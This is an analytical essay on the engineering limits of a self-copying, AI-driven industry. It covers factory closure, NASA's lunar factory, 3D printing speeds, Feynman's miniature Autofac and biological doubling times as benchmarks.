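The Model T fits this account well, but the length of the shutdown is weak evidence for it. WardsAuto says that Henry Ford stopped production before the company had developed a successor, so the company probably spent part of the shutdown designing one. AI could have shortened the design work, and a better-prepared company could have built many of the new tools while the old car was still selling.

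Later evidence suggests that factories can avoid much of the trade-off. *Flexibility Versus Efficiency?* examines two major model changes at NUMMI, a California car plant that Toyota ran as a joint venture with General Motors. The plant appeared far above the industry average in both efficiency and flexibility. It had standard procedures for changing its routines, and its workers and suppliers helped prepare for new models while still making the old ones.

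Adler, Goldoftas and Levine (1997), in *Stability and Change at NUMMI*, describe how the car plant mixed different models on the same line throughout the day, so it had to keep set-up times short. The plant opened with only a few robots. New production workers received more than 250 hours of training in their first six months, and teams planned their own tasks in detail. Much of NUMMI's flexibility therefore came from people, and in a fully automated plant general-purpose robots would have to provide that flexibility.

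### Can a set of machines make all its own parts?

An industry that copies itself has to make all the machines it uses, while a company can buy the ones it can't make. A self-copying system's closure is the share of its parts and materials that it can make without outside supply.

William Bradley, then a consultant at NASA, proposed a simple test for closure in 1980. Someone takes apart every machine in a workshop and lists the pieces. If the workshop can make every piece, then people or robots with enough steel and energy can use it to build another workshop. Freitas and Merkle reproduce much of Bradley's report.

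Bradley thought a single machine might do the work of a lathe, a milling machine and a drill, with a small furnace to harden its tools and a grinding wheel to sharpen them. This would shorten the list of parts considerably. But the workshop would still need to bring in motors, abrasives and steel from outside, as well as computer chips for the robots that would replace its operators.

A factory that can't make its own ball bearings needs to add bearing-making machines, which may contain other parts it can't make. *Self Replicating Lunar Factory* (1982), from a NASA study, points out that the list of parts the factory must make stays finite only if each part adds, on average, less than one new part to the list. If the list starts with 1,000 parts and each adds 0.5 new ones, it ends at 2,000. If each adds 0.9, it ends at 10,000.

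The last few per cent of materials are hard to supply because some are rare. The NASA study calculates how many kilograms of lunar soil a factory must process to obtain enough of one element for a kilogram of machinery:

soil needed = element's share of the machinery / (its share of the soil × fraction recovered)

Lunar soil is 13.2% iron, and the study assumes that factories recover 93% of each element. A kilogram of machinery that is half iron would need about 4 kg of soil. Copper makes up only 14 parts per million of the soil, so a kilogram of machinery containing 0.1% copper would need 75 kg.

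The study found that a factory could reach more than 90% closure by processing 2 to 14 kg of soil per kilogram of machinery. Reaching 100% took 45 kg if the factory was designed around 18 elements, and nearly 3,000 kg if it used the same 84 elements as US industry. A self-copying industry could therefore gain a lot by replacing rare materials with common ones, even if its machines worked slightly worse.

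### NASA's lunar factory

The same study contains the most detailed early design for a self-copying factory. A 100-ton "seed" would land on the Moon, spend a year unfolding into a disc 120 metres across, and then make 100 tons of its own components each working year. NASA was interested because of an earlier estimate, described by Freitas and Merkle, that a 100-ton factory would need 6,000 years to make a million tons of solar cells if it couldn't copy itself, but less than 20 if it could.

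The design has eight subsystems:

| Subsystem | Job | Estimated mass (tons) |
|---|---|---|
| Transponder network | Helps mobile robots find their position | 1 |
| Paving robots | Melt soil into floor slabs | 12 |
| Mining robots | Dig, haul and level soil | 4.4 |
| Chemical processing | Extracts elements from soil | 15–76 |
| Fabrication | Casts and cuts parts, makes electronics | 0.1–20 |
| Assembly | Stores parts, builds and repairs machines | 6–7 |
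| Central computer | Coordinates the factory | 2.2 |
| Solar canopy | Supplies electricity | 22 |

The mining robot is the clearest example of a general-purpose machine, since it is a modified front loader that can also dig cellars, fill in old pits and tow other robots. The chemical plants are much more specialised, and are probably the heaviest part of the seed.

The masses total 63 to 146 tons, and the estimate for fabrication alone varies 150-fold. The team chose 100 tons partly because four Apollo missions could carry roughly that much. The one-year copying time was also a trial value, and the team estimated the equipment needed to achieve it. The study calls its figures crude and the design a proof of principle.

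The study reports that output could reach a million tons a year within ten years, but its table of growth rates allows two calendar years for each working year, presumably because a solar-powered factory would stop during the long lunar night. Reaching that output would therefore take 20 calendar years. The forecast also assumes that every new machine immediately helps to build the next ones. If each factory only built its own copy, output after 20 years would be about 51,000 tons.

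The team designed the seed to make everything it needed, including electronics, but suggested that importing the last 5–10% from Earth might be cheaper. Previous studies of manufacturing in space had reached 90–96% closure, with Earth supplying "vitamin parts" that were light but hard to make, such as microelectronics, ball bearings and precision instruments.

Importing even a small share of each factory can limit growth, because imports would have to grow as fast as the number of factories. If 5% of each 100-ton factory came from Earth, the first copy would need 5 tons of imports, but doubling from 1,000 factories to 2,000 would need 5,000 tons.

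*Bootstrapping Space Industry* (2017) proposes starting with much lower closure and raising it gradually. People on Earth would operate the first machines remotely, and rockets would land as little as 12 tons of equipment on the Moon over about 20 years. By the end, the industry would weigh at least 156 tons and be able to make everything it needed.

NASA never funded its own team's plan, so nobody has tested it. The problem is easier on Earth, where industry as a whole already makes all its own machines with human help. But according to the study, the smallest set of machines that could do this is unknown.

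### What automated factories have achieved

Robots have helped to build robots since 1981, when the Japanese company Fanuc opened a $38 million factory that ran for one or two shifts a day without anyone present. Freitas and Merkle report that the factory was uneconomic and eventually closed. Fanuc tried again in 1998 with a two-armed robot that used a camera and force sensors to assemble smaller robots. Both systems come close to the first stage of NASA's development plan, in which a robot builds a copy of itself from ready-made parts. The later stages, in which machines also make the parts and then the materials, are much harder.

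General-purpose machine tools can be very productive when a computer keeps them busy. Freitas and Zachary (1981) describe a system at the manufacturer Ingersoll-Rand with six computer-controlled tools around a loop of conveyors. It could make about 500 different parts, and up to 16 kinds at once, with a staff of four. Matching its output would have taken about 30 manual machines and 30 operators. But a line dedicated to any one of those parts might have made it faster.

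Assembly was harder to automate than machining. Haas Automation, an American toolmaker, ran its machine shop almost unattended on the second shift but assembled its products on a single staffed shift. By 2004, some factories making keyboards and textiles had nobody on the production floor, but Freitas and Merkle concluded that partial automation was usually cheaper than full automation. People still did most of the wiring, repairs and troubleshooting.

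Specialised lines can also run far below capacity at first, as Tesla's Cybercab line did in the spring of 2026.

### Humanoids first, or specialised machines?

Humanoid robots could take over much of the work that automated factories still leave to people. Forethought expects many of the first robots to be humanoid because most existing equipment is designed for human workers. Later robots and equipment could be more efficient if they weren't designed around the human body.

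In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra and Lee disagree about how much of the work general-purpose robots will do. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the AI evaluation group METR, expects them to do most of the mining, construction and repair, including tasks that nobody planned for. She compares this to cognitive work, where specialised programs mastered arithmetic and chess, but the same more general systems took over both writing and coding.

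Timothy B. Lee, a journalist, argues that humanoids make little sense for most tasks today. A simpler robot that is cheaper, more durable and easier to repair can often do 90% of the job, while a person carries the parts to it. He expects this combination to remain the better choice for a long time.

This is a good argument against humanoids while people are available, but an industrial explosion would eventually run short of people. Lee himself thinks replacing people completely would require humanoids. He points out that the remaining jobs are scattered across places like mines, crawl spaces and telephone poles, so a few workers in one place couldn't do them all.

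The break-even calculation helps explain why these jobs come last. Each is too rare to repay the cost of a specialised machine, so a robot that can do hundreds of them has an advantage even if it is slow at each. The robot might not need to be very humanlike, however. Lee suggests that if machines had bigger knobs, cheap, reliable robots with poor hands could do most tasks.

A human shape would also become less of an advantage as industry grew. New equipment would soon far outnumber the old, and designers could fit it to whichever robots were quickest to build.

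## How much of the work could 3D printing do?

3D printing, also called additive manufacturing, makes a part by adding material layer by layer or point by point. It needs no moulds or dies, so one printer can make thousands of different parts, which would suit an industry that has to build all its own machines. But printers are slow for their size and price, so they would probably make only a small share of an expanding industry's parts by weight, mostly moulds, complicated components and prototypes.

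### What limits a printer's speed

The cheapest printers melt a plastic filament by pushing it through a heated tube, then lay it down in lines. Plastic conducts heat poorly, so the filament's core heats slowly. Researchers at Binghamton University explain that the printer can't squeeze the filament through its nozzle unless the core is hot enough. *Upper bound of feed rates in thermoplastic material extrusion based additive manufacturing*, by Luo, Wang and colleagues, places the speed limit at the point where the filament moves so fast that its core is still solid when it reaches the nozzle.

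Thinner filament doesn't raise the maximum flow, because halving the diameter cuts the heating time to a quarter but also cuts the plastic in each centimetre to a quarter. Engineers can instead lengthen the heater, add nozzles, or melt plastic pellets with a turning screw, which heats them by friction but lays down much coarser lines. Gutowski, Cooper and colleagues (2017) found in *Note on the Rate and Energy Efficiency Limits for Additive Manufacturing* that plastic extrusion had become more than 100 times faster in a decade, and laser printing of metal about ten times faster.

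In laser powder bed fusion, a common way to print metal, a blade spreads a thin layer of powder and a laser melts the powder in the shape of the part's cross-section. The platform then drops by one layer and the cycle repeats.

build rate = laser speed × spacing between lines × layer thickness

A printer builds 22 cubic centimetres an hour if its laser moves at 1 metre a second, with lines 0.1 mm apart and layers 0.06 mm thick. DMRC, a research centre at Paderborn University, lists about 25 for a printer with one 400-watt laser.

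The mirrors could steer the beam faster, at up to 7 metres a second in printers from the German manufacturer EOS, but it is difficult to keep the small pool of molten metal stable. If the beam moves too fast for its power, the pool is too shallow to bond with the layer below. If the beam delivers too much energy in one place, it drills a deep, narrow cavity called a keyhole, which can leave pores in the metal. A pool that gets too long can break up into beads.

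*AgentAM* (2026), which describes an AI agent that chooses laser settings, predicts these defects from the pool's shape. It predicts poor bonding when the pool is shallower than the powder layer, and keyhole defects when the pool is deeper than 1.25 times its width. Estimates of the pool length at which beads form range from about two to nearly four times the pool's width. Better laser settings can't prevent every defect, because unevenly spread powder can cause all three, according to *Powder Spreading and Layer Deposition in Metal Powder Bed Fusion* (2026).

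Manufacturers have therefore added more lasers, but soot and spatter from one laser can spoil the metal another is melting (Feist, Brück and Wangenheim, 2024, *Development of PBF Additive Manufacturing Machine NXG 600E*). The paper's 12-laser printer can keep the lasers out of each other's smoke, but its highest-quality setting takes 90% longer to scan than its fastest.

Three other methods avoid some of these problems:

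- **Binder jetting** glues the powder together, which is fast because the printer melts nothing. A furnace then sinters the part, fusing the grains without fully melting them. If the powder fills 60% of the part's volume before sintering and 98% after, every dimension shrinks by about 15%. Uneven shrinkage bends the part, and thick parts need a long time in the furnace.
- **Wire deposition** melts wire with an electric arc, a laser or an electron beam. It can lay down several kilograms an hour, but the beads are thick, heat builds up in the part, and a machine tool usually has to cut the surface to its final shape.
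- **Whole-area exposure** hardens an entire layer of liquid resin with one projected image, so a full tray takes no longer per layer than a single part. Fresh resin has to flow in before the next layer, and the hardening resin gives off heat. For metal, the light source would still have to supply enough energy to melt the whole layer.

### How fast could a laser melt metal?

Heating and melting a kilogram of steel takes about 1.2 megajoules. A one-kilowatt laser supplies 3.6 megajoules an hour, so it could melt at most 3 kg of steel an hour, even if the metal absorbed all the light and lost no heat.

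Printers build much less metal than their lasers could melt in theory. The 400-watt laser at Paderborn could melt up to 1.2 kg of steel an hour, but the printer builds only 25 cubic centimetres, or 0.2 kg. 3D Printing Industry (2026) reports that the Chinese manufacturer Farsoon claims up to 1,440 cubic centimetres an hour, or 6.4 kg, for a new 16-laser printer working in a titanium alloy. Its lasers' combined 16 kilowatts could melt roughly 40 kg of titanium an hour. At these rates, each printer builds about a sixth of what its lasers could melt, because metal reflects some of the light, heat leaks into the solid part, and the laser has to remelt some of the layer below to bond with it.

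Actual print jobs are slower than the advertised maximum. *SLM Solutions’ NXG XII 600E Offers Extended Build Envelope* (Additive Manufacturing Media) gives a top rate for the 12-laser printer that must mean 1,000 cubic centimetres an hour. *SLM Solution’s “Miracle Machine”* (Fabbaloo, 2020) describes an example from the manufacturer in which a shorter version of the printer took 21 hours to make a 15.5 kg aluminium housing, or about 280 cubic centimetres an hour. A 120 kg aircraft part took 69 hours, or 1.7 kg an hour.

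Conventional machines can shape material far faster than 3D printers. The figures below for casting, stamping and moulding are round numbers assumed for typical large-scale production, and the printer's price is also a round assumption.

| Process | Example | Kilograms per hour | Assumed machine price | Kilograms per hour per $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laser printing | 120 kg aircraft part in 69 hours | 1.7 | $3 million | 0.6 |
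| Die casting | 50 kg aluminium part every 2 minutes | 1,500 | $10 million | 150 |
| Stamping | 5 kg steel panel every 5 seconds | 3,600 | $30 million | 120 |
| Injection moulding | 200-gram plastic part every 30 seconds | 24 | $200,000 | 120 |

On these assumptions, the printer makes about 1/200 as much per dollar of equipment. The table leaves out the cost of dies and moulds, which matters a lot for short runs but little for a million identical parts. Cheaper printers narrow the gap only slightly. All3DP reports that a new metal printer from One Click Metal costs $180,000. If it could print 0.2 kg an hour, it would make 1.1 kg an hour per $1 million of equipment.

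Printing also uses a lot of energy. The four-laser EOS M 400-4 typically draws 22 kilowatts, and Electronics Datasheets' *M 400-4* gives its build rate as 100 cubic centimetres an hour. For steel, that comes to 100 megajoules per kilogram, about 80 times the energy needed to melt it. Making steel from ore takes only about 20 megajoules per kilogram.

### How long would a printer take to print itself?

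Farsoon's printer weighs 52 tons. At its maximum rate, it would take 340 days to print its own weight in titanium. If it averaged the same fraction of its maximum rate as the 12-laser printer did on the aluminium housing, it would take more than three years.

Even at the maximum rate, printers that made all the parts for new printers and nothing else would take about eight months to double in number. If half their output went into other machines, doubling would take more than 15 months. That is slower than the one-year baseline for industry as a whole, even without counting the equipment that makes the powder and finishes the parts.

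Larger printers have improved on this only a little. Farsoon's printer builds 14 times as fast as the M 400-4 but weighs 11 times as much. Gutowski and colleagues similarly found that laser printing had reached a plateau, where faster printing takes proportionally more power.

Freitas and Merkle estimated in 2004 that printers weighing 200 to 500 kg had an effective replication time of one to three months. But no printer can yet make all its own parts. 3D printers that use lasers need laser diodes and optical fibres made from very pure materials, polished lenses and mirrors, and computer chips. Their motors need insulated copper windings and usually magnets, and their bearings need hard surfaces ground to within micrometres. A metal printer could make the housings for many of these components, but other machines would have to make the working parts.

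Printing the heavy frame would also be wasteful, since a factory could weld or cast it. If only 2% of the printer's weight needed printing, the printer could print that much in a week at its maximum rate.

### What RepRap copied

RepRap, an open-source project started by the engineer Adrian Bowyer, tried to build a printer that could make as many of its own parts as possible. *RepRap* (Jones, Haufe and colleagues, 2011) explains that the team rejected laser printing because a printer was unlikely to be able to make a laser, and milling because milling machines need massive bases to withstand the cutting forces. The team chose plastic filament, and designed the printer so that people could buy the remaining parts cheaply and assemble it by hand.

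In 2008, a RepRap printer made all but one of the plastic parts for a second printer. The second printer worked as well as the first, and made the missing part, a belt tensioner, for itself in about 20 minutes.

RepRap made 48% of its own parts by count, excluding nuts, bolts and washers, or 13% including them. The RepRap website gives a figure of 70% but no counting method. The share was smaller by weight, with only about 1.1 kg of printed plastic in the 7 kg second version. Builders had to buy the motors, electronics, steel rods, belts and bearings. Some replaced the ball bearings with plain ones, which raised the share of self-made parts to 57%.

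At 19 millilitres of finished part an hour, one RepRap printer could make the plastic parts for another in about two and a half days. The number of printers grew much more slowly, doubling every three months from four at the start of 2008 to about 4,500 two and a half years later. That total includes printers derived from RepRap that could not copy their own parts. Growth depended on people wanting a printer, buying the other components and assembling it, so printing speed was probably not the main limit.

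### Powder, finishing and inspection

Metal powder costs much more than ordinary metal. Printing-grade steel powder typically sells for tens of dollars a kilogram, while basic steel costs about one dollar. To make it, producers have to melt the metal, spray it into droplets, sort the grains by size and keep out oxygen. Remelting steel takes much less energy than making it from ore, so large-scale production could probably make powder much cheaper.

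Finishing may be harder to avoid. Feist and colleagues list removing supports, heat treatment and machining among the steps that can follow printing. They also tested their printer using X-ray scans that could detect flaws as small as 45 micrometres. A self-expanding industry that relied on printers would therefore still have to copy furnaces, machine tools and scanners.

One of the largest examples of metal printing so far shows the finishing steps involved. Apple set out to make millions of identical watch cases, and in 2025 it printed all its titanium ones (Apple 2025). Each printer has six lasers and takes 20 hours to build more than 900 layers. An operator then vacuums off the loose powder, an ultrasonic shaker removes the rest, an electrified wire cuts the cases apart, and cameras check each one before final finishing.

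Apple says printing its watch cases halves the raw material needed and saved more than 400 tons of titanium in 2025, which implies that the printed cases used about 400 tons. At 25 cubic centimetres per laser an hour, printing that much would take about 70 printers running all year. Watch cases suit printing unusually well because they are small, titanium is expensive, and the older method cut away much of the metal.

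Metal printing is still tiny compared with the rest of metalworking. *Incodema3D Buys 14 Metal EOS Systems* (Peels, 2026) reports that the print service Incodema3D became one of the world's largest operators of metal printers when it bought 14 more. EOS has installed more than 500 of its M 400-4 printers. If 500 of them printed steel nonstop, they would make about 3,500 tons a year, compared with world steel production of nearly two billion tons.

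### Where printing would help most

Printing could speed up industry most by making tools for faster machines. Suppose a printer takes 29 hours to make a 50 kg steel mould at 1.7 kg an hour. If the mould lasts for 100,000 plastic parts of 200 grams each, it shapes 20 tons of plastic, or nearly 700 kg for each hour of printing. At the Formnext (2025) trade fair in Frankfurt, the printer manufacturer BLT presented a Slovenian customer that prints tools for large-scale die casting and injection moulding.

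A printed mould can also have curved cooling channels close to its surface, which are difficult to drill. Cooling often takes up most of the moulding cycle. If better channels cut a 30-second cycle to 24 seconds, the same moulding machine would make 25% more parts. Printing won't eliminate all of the three months it can take to make a mould, because the mould still needs designing, machining and testing.

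Printing also suits complicated parts needed in small numbers. In an interview published by GE Additive, David Bentley of the manufacturer Protolabs recommends it for complex designs that merge several components into one. Feist and colleagues show two 1.5-metre nickel-alloy pylons for jet engines that were printed together in 169 hours. That is slow for a car factory, but may be quick for a part that would otherwise need special tooling and many welds.

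Printing becomes less attractive as volumes grow. If a part costs $50 to print, or $2 to mould after spending $50,000 on the mould, moulding becomes cheaper after about 1,040 parts. An industry that doubled every few months would soon need more than that of most standard parts, unless it kept changing their designs.

Printing could save the most time on those changes, because a printer can start on a new design without waiting for new tools. Nikon SLM Solutions' *NXG 600E* gives a build time of seven days for a rocket thrust chamber, the part of an engine where the fuel burns. One printer could therefore make about 50 versions in a year, including ones designed by AI, though each would also need finishing and a test firing. If the final version were cast instead, engineers would have to test it again, because cast metal can differ from printed metal in its strength and flaws.

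## Do smaller machines produce faster?

A smaller machine can usually cut, move or assemble its own weight in parts in less time than a larger one. The same isn't true of furnaces and chemical plants, so industry as a whole would gain less from shrinking its machines than a machine shop would.

### Shorter distances, quicker work

A robot arm that carries parts 1 metre at 1 metre a second takes one second per trip. An arm a fifth as long, moving at the same speed, carries parts 20 cm in a fifth of a second.

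The parts are also a fifth as long, wide and tall, so each weighs 1/125 as much. The small arm makes five times as many trips, so it moves 1/25 as much material per second. But the arm itself also weighs 1/125 as much, so it moves its own weight in parts in a fifth of the time.

For a machine of length L whose tools move at speed v, mass grows with L³ and output with vL². The time it needs to process its own mass is therefore proportional to:

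L³ / (vL²) = L / v

If machines were N times smaller, industry would need N² times as many of them for the same output, but together they would weigh only 1/N as much.

The argument depends on small tools moving as fast as large ones. That is reasonable for cutting steel, because cutting too fast overheats a tool of any size. Dernocua's *Scaling laws*, a set of engineering notes, reaches the same result for machines limited by their strength. A part five times smaller is five times as strong relative to its weight, so it can withstand five times the acceleration. It also travels a fifth as far per stroke, so it can make five times as many strokes per second while moving at the same speed.

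### A machine shop in a shed

The engineer Carl Feynman (2024), in *It's time for a self-reproducing machine*, used this argument to design a machine shop that could copy itself. His "Autofac" would be a metal shed about a metre in each direction, weighing 50 kg. It would contain a two-armed robot 30 cm tall, a computer-controlled mill and lathe, a grinder, an oven, and equipment for making wire, sheet metal, screws, motor windings and ball bearings. Everything would be about a fifth of normal size, and AI in a distant data centre would run the shop.

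Feynman first estimated how long a machinist would need to build an ordinary machine shop. He took the price of the machines, subtracted the cost of the steel and treated the rest as wages. The answer was about a year, and a professional machinist agreed. He then made three adjustments:

1 year × 1/5 for size × 1/4 for running day and night × 2 for clumsy robots = 0.1 years

That is about five weeks. Treating the whole price as wages overstates the work, because prices also include transport and profit. But Feynman acknowledges he may have overlooked some specialised machines that toolmakers use to save labour.

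The adjustment for size is probably too generous, because some of the machinist's year is spent on work that doesn't get quicker in a smaller shop, such as planning or working out why a part doesn't fit. If such work took up a quarter of the year, shrinking the shop would save 60% of the year instead of 80%, and the Autofac would take ten weeks to copy itself.

### Multiplying small and building large

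An Autofac can make only small parts, but it could build a slightly larger Autofac, which could build an even larger one. Because small machines copy themselves fastest, Feynman would do nearly all the copying at the smallest size and build large machines only at the end.

He compares one Autofac with one full-size shop that is run by the same kind of robots and would take 25 weeks to copy itself. After a year there would be about 1,000 Autofacs with a total weight of 50 tons, and four shops with a total weight of 25 tons. After two years the Autofacs would weigh 50,000 tons in total and the shops 100 tons.

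Getting back to full size would take some of that time. If the machines in each generation were twice the length of those in the last, and each generation produced its own weight in larger machines, the three steps needed would take 5, 10 and 20 weeks. Assigning more machines to each step could shorten these times.

The full plan puts a billion Autofacs on Baffin Island in the Canadian Arctic within three years. They would make their own steel and get electricity from windmills, but each new Autofac would need about a kilogram of electronics, copper wire, abrasives and other supplies from outside. Several commenters on the essay thought this understated the problem, because most of the difficulty is in making those supplies. Feynman estimated the inputs by weight, and steel is heavy but easy to make.

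The imports would also have to double every five weeks. During the last five-week doubling, other factories would have to supply 500 million kits, or about 14 million a day. That is roughly four times the world's rate of smartphone production, and an Autofac's cameras, radio and motor controllers are at least as complicated as a phone.

Feynman replied that he expected the project to be large and take many years, and that it probably wouldn't be feasible until AI was close to human level. The industrial explosion scenario already assumes AI of that kind, so the reliance on imports is the more serious objection. An industry that made its own electronics would need chip plants and a chemical industry, and Feynman's size argument doesn't apply to most of that equipment.

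Faster machine shops would also do little to speed up the rest of industry. Binder calculates that US machine shops could do all the machine-shop work needed to replace their own capital, including work for their suppliers, in 19 days. In the same calculation, the whole economy takes seven months to double, so machine shops do not limit its growth.

### The trend in living things

Small organisms also reproduce sooner than large ones. Freitas and Merkle plotted replication time against mass for 126 species and nine artificial systems, most of them only proposals, and fitted a single line:

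t = 1.78 × 10⁷ · M^(1/4)

Here t is in seconds and M in kilograms. By this formula, a 10⁻¹⁵ kg bacterium should take 53 minutes to reproduce, a one-milligram insect six and a half days, and a 50 kg Autofac a year and a half. Feynman's estimate is therefore about 15 times faster than the trend.

Freitas and Merkle describe several proposed machines as close to the line, but on a chart that covers 20 orders of magnitude, "close" can mean a factor of ten:

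| Design | Mass | Time on the trend | Time its designers gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auxon, a self-copying machine | 20 kg | 14 months | 4½ months |
| Autofac (not in the original data) | 50 kg | 18 months | 5 weeks |
| NASA's lunar factory | 100 tons | 10 years | 1 year |
| Freitas's self-copying space probe | 443 tons | 15 years | 54 years |

These are design figures, so they are not evidence that machines follow the trend. A Lego robot that researchers had built copied itself much faster than the line predicts. It was simple, and Freitas and Merkle say replication time also depends on the number of parts and how much the machine has to make for itself. The Autofac also starts with ready-made electronics and castings, which could explain some of its 15-fold advantage.

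The formula fails for industry as a whole. The world's buildings, roads and machines weigh about a trillion tons, so by the formula they would need about 3,000 years to copy themselves, but the baseline estimates are about one year. An industry contains many units that work at the same time, so the size of each unit matters much more than total weight.

Time grows with the fourth root of mass in these living things, but with the cube root in Feynman's argument about machines. If mass rises 1,000-fold, time rises 5.6-fold under the fourth root and tenfold under the cube root. Freitas and Merkle report an analysis by J. Storrs Hall, who found that the cube root applies to any production system built in stages that are scale models of each other. Animals and plants probably differ because they supply their tissues through branching networks such as blood vessels. If the fourth root applied to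 the Autofac, shrinking it to a fifth of its normal size would make it 3.3 times as fast instead of five times, and it would copy itself in about eight weeks.

### Is biology a floor or a ceiling?

Forethought bases its limit of days or weeks for robot doublings on how fast animals multiply. A fruit fly becomes an adult in seven days and can lay up to 100 eggs a day, so two flies could become about 200 in eight days. That is a doubling time of just over a day. Rats take about six weeks to double. Some bacteria double within hours, but Forethought thinks they may be too simple to build complicated machines.

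One reader of the note objected that evolution had no reason to find the fastest possible design, so a superintelligence should be able to find a faster one. Freitas and Merkle similarly treat biology as a guide to the minimum performance to expect from future self-copying machines. They think very small machines could be 10 to 100 times as efficient as organisms of the same size.

Do the Math's *How Much for One Protein?* (2025) takes the opposite view, arguing that even the simplest life is far more complex than anything people can build, and that machines can't copy, feed or heal themselves. If so, it may be impossible for machines to reproduce as fast as fruit flies, let alone faster. But the argument is about what people can design now, so it applies less to what a superintelligence could design.

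The animals also have an easier job than industry. Fruit flies and rats eat food that other organisms have already made, much as an Autofac starts with castings. Duckweed, a small floating plant, is a fairer comparison because it grows from sunlight, water, carbon dioxide and dissolved minerals. It still doubles in about 1.3 to 4.5 days. But duckweed doesn't have to extract metal from rock, which takes much more energy and equipment than absorbing minerals from a pond.

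Organisms also make only more of themselves. The fastest algae double every couple of hours, but Binder points out that they can't generate electricity, carry energy over long distances or maintain a large, stable structure, so they couldn't power an economy. Biology proves that complicated things can copy themselves within days, but it doesn't limit how quickly or slowly machines that must also produce steel and computer chips could do so.

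Crowding would slow small machines too. An Autofac uses 3 kilowatts, nearly all of which ends up as heat. One standing alone can easily lose this heat through its walls and roof, but a solid cube of 1,000 would have only a tenth as much outside surface per machine. Small machines would therefore need to spread out or have cooling systems, as large animals do.

### Where large equipment is better

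Large furnaces keep their heat better than small ones. In a furnace a fifth the size in every dimension, each kilogram of steel would lose heat five times as fast. Feynman guesses that a steel mill should melt at least a cubic metre of steel at a time, enough for about 100 Autofacs. At five batches a day, one mill could supply 15,000 Autofacs. Starting from one Autofac, reaching that number would take about 14 doublings, or 70 weeks.

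However, larger machines don't always have the advantage in processes that involve heat. Thin castings, like thin printer filament, heat and cool much faster than thick ones, and a casting one-fifth as thick could cool up to 25 times as fast.

Chemical plants have a different problem. If a reaction takes an hour, it takes an hour in a small tank too, so small tanks produce no more for their volume and need more wall to hold it. Engineers estimate the cost of plants with the six-tenths rule:

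cost ∝ capacity^0.6

A plant with ten times the capacity costs only about four times as much. Replacing one large plant with 125 small ones of the same total capacity would cost about seven times as much. Both figures are based on a rough average for plants built at today's prices for labour and design.

Industry could still grow faster with small plants if they were much quicker to build. Suppose large plants produce 2.5 times as much per dollar as small ones, in line with the rule, but take a year to build instead of a month. Suppose also that small plants would allow a growth rate of 1 a year if they could be built instantly. Industry would then double in about nine months with either kind. If both kinds became four times as productive, it would double in 2.7 months with small plants and 4.8 months with large ones. Comparing plants by today's costs therefore understates the advantage of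 small plants when growth is fast.

Shrinking a mill weakens its electric motor more than it reduces the force needed for cutting. A mill a fifth as long needs 1/25 the cutting force, because its cut is a fifth as wide and a fifth as deep. With the same magnets and the same current through each square millimetre of wire, its motor would produce only 1/125 of the force. Small motors lose heat more easily, so this one could take about twice the current, but that would still provide less than half the force needed. Feynman accepts that the Autofac's motors would have to be relatively large. *Scaling laws examples*, a set of lecture notes, points out that electrostatic forces become stronger than magnetic ones in much smaller machines, so their motors might use electrostatic forces instead.

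Precision is also harder at smaller scales. A grinder accurate to 5 micrometres can make a 50 mm shaft to within one part in 10,000, but a 10 mm shaft only to within one part in 2,000. A one-fifth-scale machine bends less under its smaller loads, so it can be as accurate relative to its size as a full-size one, but only if its parts are five times as accurate in absolute terms. Feynman stopped at one-fifth scale partly because he wanted to avoid watchmakers' techniques.

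Friction also matters more in smaller machines, because they have more surface for their weight. Freitas and Merkle note that ordinary sliding bearings wouldn't work in present-day machines a few micrometres across.

Finally, small machines have many more parts to check. Machines a fifth of the size must carry out 125 times as many operations to make the same weight of goods, and each operation can go wrong. In the discussion of Feynman's essay, someone who had worked at an automated machining company described how often people still had to step in. Robots there could often run alone for six hours or more, but workers replaced cutting edges once or twice a shift, then spent 30 to 60 minutes getting parts back to the right size. On bad runs, they cleared tangled metal shavings every 15 minutes. If small machines failed as often per operation, the same output would bring 125 times as many interruptions.

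### What miniature factories have achieved

The idea of machine shops that build smaller machine shops goes back to a 1959 lecture by the physicist Richard Feynman, Carl Feynman's father. He imagined remote-controlled hands making quarter-size hands and tools, which would make another set a quarter of that size, and so on. At 1/4,000 of normal size, a billion lathes would use less than 2% of the material in one ordinary lathe. But Freitas and Merkle quote his warning that each generation would be less accurate than the last unless it improved its precision, for example by polishing its screws against matching nuts.

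To stop errors building up from one Autofac to the next, Carl Feynman would use methods like those toolmakers developed between about 1750 and 1840, when they had to make accurate machines with less accurate ones.

Engineers have since built very small machines, but mostly with larger equipment and a lot of handwork. In 1994, the Japanese company Nippondenso made a working electric car 4.8 mm long, a thousandth as long as Toyota's first model. Workers assembled its 24 parts by hand with a tool that biologists use to handle cells, and each one cost more than a full-size luxury car. The motor showed wear after about half an hour of running, and a tenth of a microgram of oil made the wheels seize.

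The car also shows how the assumption of constant speed can fail. It reached 10 cm a second, while a full-size car might reach 100 km an hour, nearly 300 times as fast. The small car therefore covered its own length about 3.6 times as often as the full-size car would, far short of the 1,000 times expected if both moved at the same speed. A small robot that three Japanese companies presented in 1999 could lift almost twice its own weight, but took more than two seconds to move its own length of 5 mm.

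By 2004, research groups in Japan, Europe and the United States were working on tabletop factories. Carnegie Mellon University was developing one from interchangeable robot modules that could assemble small electromechanical products. A group at Berkeley planned a desktop system that would fold, glue and assemble parts a tenth of a millimetre across into tiny robots. The group described its goal as a minimal factory for making these robots, "rather than self-replicating".

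A factory that makes small robots is much easier to build than one that makes another factory. Foresight Institute's *Scaling KSRM Design Considerations* observes that most robotic workcells are more complex than anything they make, and that engineers have done little work on workcells that copy themselves. It suggests starting with a machine that builds up parts from raw material, a mill to make the parts accurate and a pair of remote-controlled arms, then seeing how much of their own equipment they could reproduce.

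Slow copying may help explain why so few people have tried. Freitas and Merkle estimate that a machine shop or industrial park would take months to a year to copy itself, so growing a millionfold would take 20 rounds of copying, or 2 to 20 years. Investors usually want their money back within three to five years, and they might end up with an obsolete factory. At five weeks per copy, the same growth would take just under two years.

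## What can AI already design in the physical world?

By late 2026, AI systems had designed electronic devices, rocket engines and simple robots that worked when people built them. Few of these designs went beyond prototypes, and hardly any were for machines that factories use to make other things.

A design starts as a file, which may be only a plausible drawing. It may then work in a simulation, be built, pass a physical test and go into mass production. AI benchmarks mostly cover the file and simulation stages, because those are easy to check.

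| Design | Furthest stage | What people supplied | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stent reshaped by a language model | Simulated | An adjustable model and a goal | Original stent, industrial optimiser |
| Three electronic devices by Claude Fable 5.2 | Built, and worked | A short request, assembly | No baseline |
| Small device by GPT-6 Astra | Small batch of prototypes | A brief, manufacturing | No baseline |
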